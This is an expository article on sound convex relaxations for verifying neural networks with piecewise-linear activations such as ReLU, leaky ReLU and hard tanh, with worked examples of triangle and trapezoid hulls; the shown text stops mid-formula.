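# Sound convex relaxations for verifying neural networks with piecewise-linear activation functions

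## What must a relaxation guarantee, and which activation functions are piecewise linear?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network behaves correctly on every input in some set. This matters when a network reads traffic signs for a car, because testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. The field grew out of older methods for proving programs correct and has held an annual competition since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers of the latest round, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still call verification an open problem.

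Many verifiers use convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear function in the network with a simpler region containing the function's graph. They then analyze that region instead of the function. The method suits piecewise-linear functions, which consist of finitely many straight pieces. The standard example is a triangle around the graph of ReLU.

### The verification problem

A feed-forward network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer applies an affine map (it multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases) and then an activation function. In the notation of Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, layer i computes

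xᵢ = actᵢ(Wᵢ xᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

Each component of this vector belongs to one neuron, and the input to a neuron's activation function is called its pre-activation. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activation functions, the layers would compose into a single affine map.

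Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small network that always returns the larger of its two inputs. It has three ReLU neurons and no biases. The pre-activations are x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂, and the output is the first ReLU value plus the second minus the third. For the input (3, 5), the pre-activations are −2, 5 and −5, the ReLU values are 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. Bollig then changes the weights to arbitrary decimals, and nobody can tell at a glance what the resulting network computes.

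We can't realistically write down in full what "correct" means for an image classifier, since a formula that picked out all pictures of a dog would make the network unnecessary. Robustness is easier to state. If a network labels a picture of a handwritten digit as 7, it is robust at that picture when every picture within a small distance ε of it gets the same label. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, write this as an implication: if ‖x_a − x_b‖ ≤ ε, then y_a = y_b, where y_a and y_b are the labels of x_a and x_b. The distance is often the largest change in any single pixel, so the permitted pictures fill a high-dimensional box around the original. A proof for a tiny ε is worth little, but if ε is too large, some of the permitted pictures may show another digit.

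The network assigns a score to each label and picks the highest, so the property requires the score for 7 to exceed the score for each of the other nine digits everywhere in the box. For each of those digits, a verifier can look for the smallest value, over the box, of the score for 7 minus the score for that digit. If all nine minima are positive, the property holds.

Finding those minima exactly is hard. Searching for an input that violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The known algorithms for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, so Bollig classes it as coNP-complete.

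*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verifier of the same name, was the first to claim that verification is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. The original argument for membership in NP was to guess an input and run the network on it, but it gave no limit on how many digits the input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece of its activation function each neuron uses. Once those choices are fixed, every activation is affine and the rest is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty lies in choosing the pieces, because a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations. If n stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

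The problem stays NP-hard even for simple architectures. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The older proofs used a separate neuron for every yes-or-no variable of a logic puzzle, so they left open whether very narrow networks were easier to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) packs all the variables into the digits of a single real input between 0 and 1, and proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide. Width 1 is solvable in polynomial time, and widths 2 and 3 are open for such inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that reasonable running times require heuristics, or networks designed or trained for easy verification.

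### What a relaxation must contain

A relaxation avoids the choice of pieces but loses precision. Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and returns ReLU(x) − x. The true outputs run from 0 to 1. A crude relaxation replaces ReLU with a rectangle in which x runs from −1 to 1 and the ReLU value r runs from 0 to 1, with no link between the two. Over this rectangle, the largest value of r − x is 2, at x = −1 and r = 1. A verifier that uses the rectangle can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 2.5, but not that it never exceeds 1.5, although both are true. The point x = −1, r = 1 violates the bound of 1.5, but it is not a real counterexample because ReLU(−1) is 0, so the verifier has to answer "unknown".

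A false proof is far worse than an answer of "unknown". If we cut the rectangle off at r = 0.5, a verifier would conclude that a network returning only ReLU(x) never outputs more than 0.5. This is false, since the input x = 1 gives an output of 1. The error arises because the smaller rectangle excludes part of the ReLU graph.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. To picture the difference, shade the set of outputs that the network can really produce, and draw a larger patch around it. The larger patch is an over-approximation. Mark the forbidden outputs in another colour. If the large patch stays clear of them, so does the small one, and the proof is sound. If the large patch touches them, the contact may lie entirely in the margin between the two patches. A complete verifier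 has to settle that case, while a verifier with a fixed relaxation may leave it open. (The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are treacherous here: for Meng and colleagues a false alarm about a safe network is a false positive, while Antal and colleagues count a failure to certify safety as a false negative.)

The competition's scoring reflects the same priorities. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150 points.

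Soundness for a single neuron means that the relaxation contains the whole graph of the activation function f over an interval [l, u], which is the set of all pairs (x, f(x)) with x between l and u. For ReLU over [−2, 3], the graph lies flat along the horizontal axis from −2 to 0 and then rises in a straight line to (3, 3). The relaxation must contain both segments, including their endpoints and the bend. The verifier has to compute l and u, called the pre-activation bounds, beforehand. Containment over [−2, 3] guarantees nothing if the pre-activation can reach 4. The neuron is unstable if a breakpoint, an input value where one piece ends and the next begins, lies strictly between l and u. If f is continuous and has no such breakpoint, its graph over [l, u] is a straight line segment, and the verifier can use the affine piece itself with no loss.

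Convexity makes the region usable, though containment alone does not require it. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Tibshirani's *Convexity I* illustrates this with a hexagon, which is convex, and a kidney shape, which is not, because a segment across the dent leaves the shape. The bent wire is not convex either, because the segment from (−2, 0) to (3, 3) leaves it immediately. When a verifier minimises a convex function, such as a difference between two scores, over a convex set, every local minimum is also the global one. Without this property, a search might stop at a local minimum that is higher than the global one, and the verifier might then "prove" something false.

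The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For pins on a board, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Any convex region that contains a graph also contains the graph's hull, so the hull is the tightest convex relaxation of that graph. How tight the relaxation is therefore depends on which variables the graph includes. Antal and colleagues draw the graph over one variable, the pre-activation. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, draw it over all the neuron's inputs, and the hull of that larger graph can exclude points that the first hull allows.

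Functions can be convex too, in a related but different sense. A function f is convex if

f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y) for all x and y and every t from 0 to 1.

The right-hand side traces the chord, the straight line between two points of the graph, so the inequality means the graph never rises above any of its chords. ReLU is a convex function even though its graph is not a convex set.

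### The activation functions

Antal and colleagues define a piecewise-linear function by dividing the real line into finitely many intervals and assigning a function of the form mx + s to each. Their definition allows jumps between the pieces, but from here on "piecewise linear" implies continuous unless a jump is mentioned. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are not piecewise linear, though two of the functions below approximate them with straight lines.

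Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, and leaves other inputs unchanged. Setting γ = 0 gives ReLU. The absolute value flips the sign of negative inputs. Hard tanh returns its input between two limits, a and b, and the nearer limit outside them; the limits are usually −1 and 1. Hard sigmoid is 0 up to x = a, rises linearly to 1 at x = b, and stays at 1 beyond that. Software libraries use different values of a and b, so Antal and colleagues keep them as parameters. The unit step jumps from a low value to a high one at a threshold, usually from 0 to 1 at x = 0.

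Max pooling, common in image networks, takes several numbers and returns the largest. It is piecewise linear over a multidimensional input space, with one piece for each input that can be the largest. Anderson and colleagues treat both max pooling and ReLU as maximums of d affine functions. For ReLU, d = 2 and one of the two functions is zero.

| Function | Formula | Convex? | Continuous? | Pieces | Inputs |
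|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | yes | yes | 2 | one |
| Leaky ReLU | max(γx, x), 0 ≤ γ < 1 | yes | yes | 2 | one |
| Absolute value | max(−x, x) | yes | yes | 2 | one |
| Hard tanh | a if x < a; x if a ≤ x ≤ b; b if x > b | no | yes | 3 | one |
| Hard sigmoid | 0 if x ≤ a; (x − a)/(b − a) if a < x < b; 1 if x ≥ b | no | yes | 3 | one |
| Unit step | 0 if x < 0; 1 if x ≥ 0 | no | no | 2 | one |
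| Max pooling | max(x₁, …, x_d) | yes | yes | d | several |

The four convex functions in the table are convex because each is a maximum of affine functions. Affine functions are convex, and as Tibshirani notes, the maximum of convex functions is also convex. Hard tanh with the usual limits is not convex, because the chord from x = 0 to x = 2 has height 0.5 at x = 1, below the function's value of 1. The table describes each function over its whole domain, but a function that is not convex overall can be convex on a shorter interval. Between −2 and 0.5, for example, the same hard tanh is flat and then rises, so it is convex there.

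These distinctions matter little for exact verification. Sälzer and Lange's argument that the problem is in NP needs only a finite number of pieces, so it covers the unit step as well as ReLU. But a relaxation replaces the pieces with one region, and which lines can safely bound that region depends on the function's shape. ReLU is the easy case because it is convex and continuous, with two pieces and a single input. How much of the argument for its triangle relaxation still holds when each of these properties changes?

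## Why is the ReLU triangle sound, and which functions inherit its proof?

If an unstable ReLU neuron's pre-activation x lies between l = −1 and u = 2, its graph runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (2, 2). The convex hull of the graph is a triangle with corners at those three points. Two sides are the graph, and the third is the chord from (−1, 0) to (2, 2). The chord climbs 2 units over a horizontal distance of 3, so its equation is y = 2(x + 1)/3.

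For any bounds with l < 0 < u, the chord runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) and has slope u/(u − l). The neuron's output y then satisfies three linear constraints, which make up the triangle relaxation:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The three constraints already imply l ≤ x ≤ u. The chord lies below 0 left of l and below the line y = x right of u, so no point outside this interval can satisfy all three.

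Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced these constraints as part of a complete verifier. The verifier picks linear pieces for the neurons, a few at a time, and a linear-programming solver checks whether any point satisfies both the picks so far and the triangles of the remaining neurons. If no point does, the verifier discards every way of completing those picks. This is safe only because the real network's values always satisfy the linear constraints, which is containment for the whole network at once. Ehlers sets this condition at the outset.

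Later the same year, *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) used the triangle to train classifiers with guaranteed robustness. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) call the triangle the PLANET relaxation, after Ehlers's solver.

The triangle gives the exact maximum in the earlier example of ReLU(x) − x for x between −1 and 1, where the rectangle could not rule out outputs above 1.5. For these bounds, the triangle has corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear function on a triangle takes its largest value at a corner, and y − x equals 1, 0 and 0 at these corners. The verifier can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 1.

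With a single neuron and a linear output, this always happens, because every corner of the triangle lies on the ReLU graph. The triangle also contains points off the graph. For l = −1 and u = 2, it allows y = 2/3 at x = 0, where ReLU returns 0. Such points start to matter when several neurons feed the same output.

The chord formula is correct only if l ≤ 0 ≤ u. Suppose l = −3 and u = −1, so that ReLU returns 0 on the whole interval. The formula gives y ≤ −(x + 3)/2, which is −1 at x = −1 and contradicts y ≥ 0. Only the point (−3, 0) satisfies both constraints between the bounds, so a verifier could prove false statements about the excluded inputs. The formula fails because it assumes that (l, 0) and (u, u) are both on the graph, and here (−1, −1) isn't. Bunel and colleagues therefore give separate rules for the stable cases, y = 0 if u ≤ 0 and y = x if l ≥ 0.

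### What convexity does

A relaxation does not have to be convex to be sound. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean and defines a sound step without reference to convexity. A step is sound if, whenever the inputs to an operation lie in the sets that the verifier has computed for them, the operation's true output lies in the set that the step returns. For a ReLU neuron, this means that the relaxation must contain the neuron's graph. The bent graph is therefore a sound relaxation of itself, and so is a triangle with a hole in it, provided the hole misses the graph. Convexity does not guarantee soundness either, since the rectangle that the previous section cut off at half height was convex but unsound.

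The convexity of the region and the convexity of the activation function help in separate ways, which are easy to confuse because the ReLU triangle involves both.

A convex region keeps the optimisation tractable, and when the region is a polygon, the optimisation can take very little computation. Bunel and colleagues split the verification problem into small subproblems, and for ReLU each one has a closed-form solution.

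A convex region also reduces the containment check to finitely many points. The ReLU graph contains infinitely many points, but it consists of two segments, and a convex set that holds both ends of a segment holds the whole segment. For l = −1 and u = 2, we only have to test three points:

| Point | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ x | y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ −1 | 0 ≤ 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | 0 ≤ 2/3 |
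| (2, 2) | 2 ≥ 0 | 2 ≥ 2 | 2 ≤ 2 |

All nine inequalities hold, so the triangle contains the entire graph.

Antal and colleagues show that a convex set containing both end points of a linear piece of f's graph contains the whole piece. If x lies between a and b on that piece, set λ = (x − a)/(b − a). Then x = (1 − λ)a + λb, and because f is affine on the piece, f(x) = (1 − λ)f(a) + λf(b). The point (x, f(x)) is a weighted average of the end points (a, f(a)) and (b, f(b)), so any convex set containing them contains it too.

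This shortcut fails for curved functions. The triangle with corners (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) has all three corners on the parabola y = x², but it misses the parabola's point (0.5, 0.25), because the triangle's lowest point at x = 0.5 has height 0.5.

The convexity of the function does a different job. It tells us which lines we can use as the sides of the region before we have checked any points. By definition, the graph of a convex function never rises above a chord, so the chord from one end to the other is an upper bound. Below the graph we can use supporting lines, which touch the graph somewhere and never rise above it. At the bend of ReLU, every line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a supporting line, and y = 0 and y = x are the two extreme cases. (Some verifiers allow only one lower line per neuron and must pick a slope. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based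 Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, point out that any slope m gives a sound upper line once the line is shifted by the largest value of f(x) − mx on [l, u], and a sound lower line with the smallest.)

We can always discard a constraint safely, since this only enlarges the region. Without the chord, a verifier could still prove that y is never negative, but it could not prove any upper limit on y. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that the chord is an edge of the hull, so no combination of the other constraints can replace it. Moving a constraint inwards can make the relaxation unsound. If we lowered the chord by even 0.01, the region would exclude (−1, 0) and (2, 2), which are real input-output pairs of the ReLU.

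### The general result for convex functions

Nothing so far depends on ReLU having two pieces or a flat one. Let f be a continuous function that is convex on [l, u] and has n linear pieces there, with fᵢ(x) = mᵢx + sᵢ on the i-th piece. Let c be the chord between the end points of the graph:

c(x) = f(l) + (f(u) − f(l))(x − l)/(u − l).

Then the convex hull of the graph over [l, u] consists of exactly those points (x, y) with l ≤ x ≤ u that satisfy

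y ≥ fᵢ(x) for every i from 1 to n, and y ≤ c(x).

We extend each linear piece across the whole interval to get a lower bound, and we use the chord joining the function's values at the two endpoints as the upper bound.

The proof starts with the lower bounds, f(x) ≥ fᵢ(x). Suppose one of them fails, so that f(x) < fᵢ(x) at some x to the right of piece i, and let p < q be two points inside the piece. The chord of f from p to x meets the line fᵢ at p and lies below it at x, so it also lies below it at q. But f equals fᵢ at q, so the graph of f lies above its chord there, which contradicts convexity. If x lies to the left of the piece, the mirror-image argument applies.

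The upper bound follows from the definition of convexity. Every x in [l, u] equals (1 − t)l + tu for some t between 0 and 1, so f(x) ≤ (1 − t)f(l) + tf(u) = c(x).

So the region contains the graph, and a verifier that uses it is sound. The region is also convex, because each linear constraint keeps the points on one side of a straight line. In fact, it is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. At any x, one of the pieces equals f(x) and none exceeds it, so the lower boundary of the region is the graph. Any point (x, y) in the region therefore lies on the vertical segment between (x, f(x)), which is on the graph, and (x, c(x)), which is on a chord between two points of the graph. Any convex set containing the graph must contain both ends of this segment, and hence (x, y).

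Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derive the same region from a more general theorem in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They prove that, for any bounded activation function, the closed convex hull lies between the greatest convex function below the graph and the smallest concave function above it. (A concave function's graph never falls below its chords.) If f is already convex, the greatest convex function below it is f. The smallest concave function above it is the chord, since a concave function that is at least f(l) at one end and at least f(u) at the other can't fall below the line between them. Salman and colleagues call the result the optimal relaxation, but they stress that it is optimal for a single nonlinear constraint, not for the network.

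The hull needs n + 1 constraints, apart from l ≤ x ≤ u. Antal and colleagues allow for up to 2n with an arbitrary piecewise-linear function, so convexity reduces the number slightly. It also makes the constraints easy to find, since we can copy them from the function's definition instead of running a hull algorithm.

For an example with three pieces, take f(x) = max(−x − 1, 0, x − 1), which is zero between −1 and 1 and rises with slope 1 on either side. Over [−2, 3], the end points are (−2, 1) and (3, 2), so the chord is y = (x + 7)/5. The hull has four constraints:

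y ≥ −x − 1, y ≥ 0, y ≥ x − 1, y ≤ (x + 7)/5.

The tightest convex relaxation of max(|x| − 1, 0) on [−2, 3] is a quadrilateral with corners (−2, 1), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 2). ReLU's relaxation is a triangle only because ReLU has a single breakpoint.

The proof uses convexity only between the bounds l and u, so it also covers functions such as hard tanh when they are convex on that interval. In that case, we may extend only the pieces that occur between the bounds.

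### Leaky ReLU and absolute value

Leaky ReLU and absolute value are both maximums of two lines that meet at 0, so the result applies when l < 0 < u. Only the lower lines and the height of the left endpoint change.

| Function | Lower constraints | Upper constraint | Upper constraint for l = −1, u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | y ≥ 0, y ≥ x | y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) | y ≤ (2x + 2)/3 |
| Leaky ReLU, 0 ≤ γ < 1 | y ≥ γx, y ≥ x | y ≤ ((u − γl)x + ul(γ − 1))/(u − l) | y ≤ 0.7x + 0.6, if γ = 0.1 |
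| Absolute value | y ≥ −x, y ≥ x | y ≤ ((u + l)x − 2ul)/(u − l) | y ≤ (x + 4)/3 |

The leaky ReLU constraints are those of Antal and colleagues. With γ = 0.1, the chord 0.7x + 0.6 matches the function at both ends, equaling −0.1 at x = −1 and 2 at x = 2. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the same chord to verify functions that certify the safety of a control system. It writes the intercept in an equivalent form, as u minus the slope times u.

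An earlier version of the work, *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023), required γ to be strictly between 0 and 1. The later version also allows γ = 0, and the proof covers values outside this range too, because max(γx, x) is convex for every γ. For γ ≤ 1, the function has slope γ for negative x and slope 1 for positive x. Setting γ = −1 gives absolute value and the constraints in the table's last row.

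All three relaxations are loosest at the breakpoint, where the chord is above the graph by (1 − γ)·u·|l|/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 2, this gap is 2/3 for ReLU, 0.6 for the leaky ReLU and 4/3 for absolute value. The factor 1 − γ is the change in slope at the breakpoint, so for given l and u, a sharper bend makes the relaxation looser.

The area of the triangle is (1 − γ)·u·|l|/2, so halving both bounds cuts it to a quarter. To shrink the triangles, Ehlers's verifier builds a linear program from the first set and solves it for the smallest and largest value of each neuron. The new bounds give smaller triangles, which can give still tighter bounds, and the verifier can repeat the process several times.

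The same triangles turn up in exact verification. A common encoding of ReLU adds a variable δ that is 0 on the flat piece and 1 on the sloping piece, and it imposes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ x − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force y = x. The encoding is therefore exact, but the yes-or-no variables make the problem hard. Solvers commonly begin by letting δ be any value from 0 to 1. For l = −1 and u = 2, the last two constraints become y ≤ 2δ and y ≤ x + 1 − δ. The constraint y ≤ 2δ means δ ≥ y/2, and substituting this into the other gives y ≤ x + 1 − y/2. This rearranges to y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3, which is the chord again. Conversely, every point of the triangle satisfies the constraints with δ = y/2. Gokavarapu proves this equivalence for all l < 0 < u.

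The leaky ReLU encoding of Anderson and colleagues works the same way. Its two upper constraints are y ≤ x − (1 − γ)l(1 − δ) and y ≤ γx + (1 − γ)uδ, and eliminating δ gives the leaky ReLU chord in the table. An exact solver that relaxes its yes-or-no variables therefore starts from the same region as a verifier that uses the triangle directly. Anderson and colleagues then tighten the encoding by adding constraints on the neuron's individual inputs, which the triangle does not take into account.

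### Concave functions and leaky ReLU with a slope above 1

If f is concave, then −f is convex, and the general result applies to −f. Multiplying y by −1 turns the picture upside down. The extended linear pieces are now upper bounds, and the chord is the lower bound:

y ≤ fᵢ(x) for every i, and y ≥ c(x).

This region is again the convex hull of the graph, with no new proof needed. The slopes of a continuous piecewise-linear function determine which version to use. The function is convex on [l, u] if its slopes never decrease from left to right, and concave if they never increase.

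Leaky ReLU shows why the slopes need checking. It is often defined as max(γx, x), but also by cases, as γx for negative inputs and x for the rest. The two definitions agree as long as γ ≤ 1. If γ = 3, the function defined by cases has slope 3 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so it is the concave function min(3x, x). The maximum then gives the wrong value on both sides of zero, with 6 instead of 2 at x = 2 and −1 instead of −3 at x = −1.

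If a verifier applies the convex constraints to this function with γ = 3, l = −1 and u = 2, it imposes y ≥ 3x, y ≥ x and y ≤ (5x − 4)/3. These require y to be at least 0 and at most −4/3 at x = 0, and at least 6 and at most 2 at x = 2. No point with x between −1 and 2 satisfies all three. The verifier searches this empty region and finds no counterexample to any property, so it declares every property proved, whether or not it is true.

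The repair is to reverse the three inequalities and leave the lines alone:

y ≤ 3x, y ≤ x, y ≥ (5x − 4)/3.

This gives a triangle with corners (−1, −3), (0, 0) and (2, 2), all of which lie on the graph of the function defined by cases. The chord formula in the table is still correct for γ > 1, since it joins the same two end points, but the chord now runs below the graph. At γ = 1 the function is the identity, and all three lines coincide.

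Slopes above 1 could be useful in verification, although leaky ReLU was meant to let a small signal through for negative inputs. Anderson and colleagues restrict γ to values between 0 and 1, as does the work on control barrier functions, but *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) defines leaky ReLU by cases for any γ ≥ 0. The paper shows how to rewrite a bound with two linear segments as a leaky ReLU layer between affine layers, so that verifiers supporting leaky ReLU could process it. In this construction, γ is the left segment's slope divided by the right segment's slope, so a bound that rises with slope 0.6 and then with slope 0.2 gives γ = 3. The paper suggests this option for future tools but does not use it in its own verifier. A tool that adopted it would need both versions of the triangle.

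Comparing the slopes shows whether a function with a single bend is convex or concave. With more bends, the slopes can rise and then fall, as those of hard tanh do (0, then 1, then 0). If the bounds span all three pieces, the function is neither convex nor concave between them, and the chord between the endpoints may cross the graph.

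## What replaces the proof when the function is not convex?

Suppose a hard tanh neuron has limits −1 and 1, and its pre-activation x lies between l = −2 and u = 3. The graph is flat from (−2, −1) to (−1, −1), rises to (1, 1), and is flat again to (3, 1). The recipe for convex functions uses the chord between the two endpoints as the upper side of the relaxation, which here is y = 0.4x − 0.2. At x = 1 the chord's height is 0.2 but the function equals 1, so the relaxation excludes (1, 1), a real input-output pair of the neuron. The chord is below the graph everywhere between x = −1/3 and x = 3.

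A verifier that relies on this chord can prove false statements. For example, if a network returns the neuron's output minus 0.4x, the chord implies that the result never exceeds −0.2, but the input x = 1 gives 0.6.

The lower bounds fail too. The recipe extends each linear piece across the whole interval and uses it as a lower bound. The climbing piece becomes y ≥ x, which requires an output of at least 3 at x = 3, where the function equals 1. The upper flat piece becomes y ≥ 1, which is false for every x below 1. No point satisfies all the constraints at once, as happened with leaky ReLU when its slope was above 1. Reversing the inequalities, which fixed that case, doesn't work here because the chord would have to stay below the graph, and at x = −1 the chord is at −0.6 while the function equals −1.

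One part of the earlier argument holds even when f is not convex. A convex region that contains both ends of a straight segment contains the whole segment, regardless of how the slope changes from one segment to the next. Antal and colleagues build a general method on this fact.

### The hull of the end points

We cut off each linear piece at l and u, discard the pieces that lie outside, and collect the end points of the rest. The relaxation is the convex hull of these points, and each edge of the hull gives one linear constraint. The n pieces have at most 2n end points, and a polygon has as many edges as corners, so there are at most 2n constraints. If f is continuous, neighbouring pieces share an end point, which reduces both the number of points and the number of constraints to at most n + 1.

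For hard tanh on [−2, 3], the points are (−2, −1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (3, 1). To find the upper side of the hull, we go through the points from left to right and drop every point that lies below the segment joining its neighbours. The point (−1, −1) lies below the segment from (−2, −1) to (1, 1), so we drop it. The point (1, 1) lies above the segment from (−2, −1) to (3, 1), so we keep it. For the lower side, we drop every point that lies above the segment joining its neighbours, which removes (1, 1) and keeps (−1, −1). Kern and colleagues use this procedure, called the monotone chain algorithm, in their tool. Because the breakpoints are already sorted from left to right, its running time grows linearly with the number of points.

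The hull has four constraints:

y ≥ −1, y ≥ (x − 1)/2, y ≤ 1, y ≤ (2x + 1)/3.

They describe a trapezoid with corners (−2, −1), (−1, −1), (3, 1) and (1, 1). Its horizontal sides have lengths 1 and 2 and lie 2 apart, so its area is 3. The chord that the ReLU recipe would have used as a side is one diagonal of this trapezoid, and the rising piece of the function is the other. The line y = x therefore gives no constraint, whereas the extended pieces of a convex function do. For the network that returned the output minus 0.4x, the largest value over the four corners is 0.6, which is the true maximum.

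Some breakpoints do not affect the hull. For example, if a function rises from (0, 0) to (1, 3), then falls to (2, 1) and on to (4, 0), the breakpoint (2, 1) lies inside the triangle formed by the other three points. The hull is that triangle, given by the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≤ 3x and y ≤ 4 − x.

Antal and colleagues prove that the hull of the end points is the smallest convex set containing the graph. The proof is short for continuous functions.

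The hull contains the whole graph. Every point of the graph lies on one of the clipped pieces, and the hull contains both ends of that piece and is convex, so it contains the point. On the hard tanh graph, for example, (0, 0) is halfway between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and (2, 1) is halfway between (1, 1) and (3, 1). Containment alone makes the relaxation sound, and the proof uses only the fact that the pieces of f are straight.

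*Minimality.* Let S be any convex set that contains the graph. The end points lie on the graph, so S contains them. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of the end points, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. A convex set contains all such averages of its points, so S contains the entire hull. (This step uses continuity, because at a jump one of the end points is missing from the graph.)

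Minimality also limits how precise any convex relaxation can be. The point (1, 0) is halfway between (−1, −1) and (3, 1), which are both on the graph of hard tanh, so every convex relaxation of the function on [−2, 3] must allow an output of 0 at x = 1, where the function returns 1. To exclude that point, a verifier must tighten the bounds, split the interval, or use information from outside this one graph.

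### Checking a line at the breakpoints

A verifier can use other linear bounds instead of the hull, either to have fewer constraints or to get a line with a particular slope, but it then needs to check that the line is a valid bound. If f is continuous and piecewise linear, a straight line is an upper bound on f over [l, u] exactly when it is at least as high as f at l, at u and at every breakpoint between them. It is a lower bound exactly when it is at most as high as f at those points.

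Checking the test points is enough because f minus the line is affine between any two neighbouring test points, and an affine function on an interval takes its largest and smallest values at the ends. If the difference is at most 0 at every test point, it is therefore at most 0 everywhere between them. Conversely, a line that bounds f on the whole interval also bounds it at the test points.

The chord y = 0.4x − 0.2 agrees with hard tanh at −2 and 3, but it is not an upper bound between them, since at x = 1 the chord is 0.2 and hard tanh is 1. Checking the two ends is enough to verify a linear upper bound on a convex function, but without convexity we also have to check the breakpoints.

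The test can also repair an unsafe line. As the previous section explained, a line of slope m becomes a sound upper bound if we raise it by the largest value of f(x) − mx on [l, u]. The test reduces this search over an interval to finitely many evaluations. For m = 0.4, the values of f(x) − 0.4x at −2, −1, 1 and 3 are −0.2, −0.6, 0.6 and −0.2. The tightest safe lines with this slope are therefore

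y ≤ 0.4x + 0.6 and y ≥ 0.4x − 0.6.

The band between them is sound, but its area is 6, twice that of the trapezoid. Kern and colleagues save about half of the evaluations by comparing slopes. On a piece whose slope is at most m, f(x) − mx is largest at the left end, and on a steeper piece it is largest at the right end. (A function that jumps needs a check on both sides of each jump.)

Every slope gives a sound upper line, but some slopes are never worth using. The upper edges of the hard tanh trapezoid have slopes 2/3 and 0. If we choose slope 1 instead, the tightest safe line is y ≤ x + 1, which meets the hull's edge y ≤ (2x + 1)/3 at x = −2 and lies above it everywhere else. Kern and colleagues prove in general that any upper line steeper than the hull's steepest upper edge can be replaced by a better line with that edge's slope. Their tool tunes one upper and one lower line for each neuron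 and uses the hull to limit their slopes.

In one experiment, they verified classifiers of handwritten digits with six smooth activation functions, using 100 images for each, and compared the hull's slope limits with looser limits taken from the function's derivative. The hull's limits raised the number of verified images for five of the six functions, from 79 to 86 and from 25 to 32 in the two clearest cases, and made no difference for the sixth. Running times rose by 25% to 62%, partly because the tool recomputes the hull for every neuron each time the bounds change. The tool first has to approximate these curved functions with straight pieces, so the times are weak evidence of how long computing hulls would take for a function with three pieces, such as hard tanh.

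### Formulas for hard tanh and hard sigmoid

For common functions, a verifier can use constraint formulas derived in advance instead of running the hull algorithm. Antal and colleagues implemented such formulas for hard tanh and hard sigmoid and left the general hull method for future work. They expect the general method to be slower because it would have to compute the constraints from scratch.

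Hard tanh with limits a and b needs a relaxation only if the neuron is unstable, which leaves three cases.

| Bounds | Shape of the graph | Lower constraints | Upper constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| l < a < u ≤ b | convex | y ≥ a, y ≥ x | y ≤ a + (u − a)(x − l)/(u − l) |
| a ≤ l < b < u | concave | y ≥ l + (b − l)(x − l)/(u − l) | y ≤ x, y ≤ b |
| l < a and u > b | neither | y ≥ a, y ≥ a + (b − a)(x − a)/(u − a) | y ≤ b, y ≤ a + (b − a)(x − l)/(b − l) |

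When the graph is convex or concave, the hull is a triangle and the earlier proof applies unchanged. When the bounds cover all three pieces, the hull is the trapezoid. Its sloping lower side joins (a, a) to (u, b), and its sloping upper side joins (l, a) to (b, b). The formulas agree where the cases meet. At u = b, for instance, the sloping lower side gives the constraint y ≥ x and the top side shrinks to a point, which leaves the triangle from the convex case.

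Tighter bounds can therefore change the shape of the relaxation as well as its size. If a verifier lowers u from 3 to 0.5 in the running example, the trapezoid of area 3 becomes a triangle of area 0.75, with corners (−2, −1), (−1, −1) and (0.5, 0.5).

Loose bounds do less damage to hard tanh than to ReLU. The area of the trapezoid is

(b − a)((a − l) + (u − b))/2,

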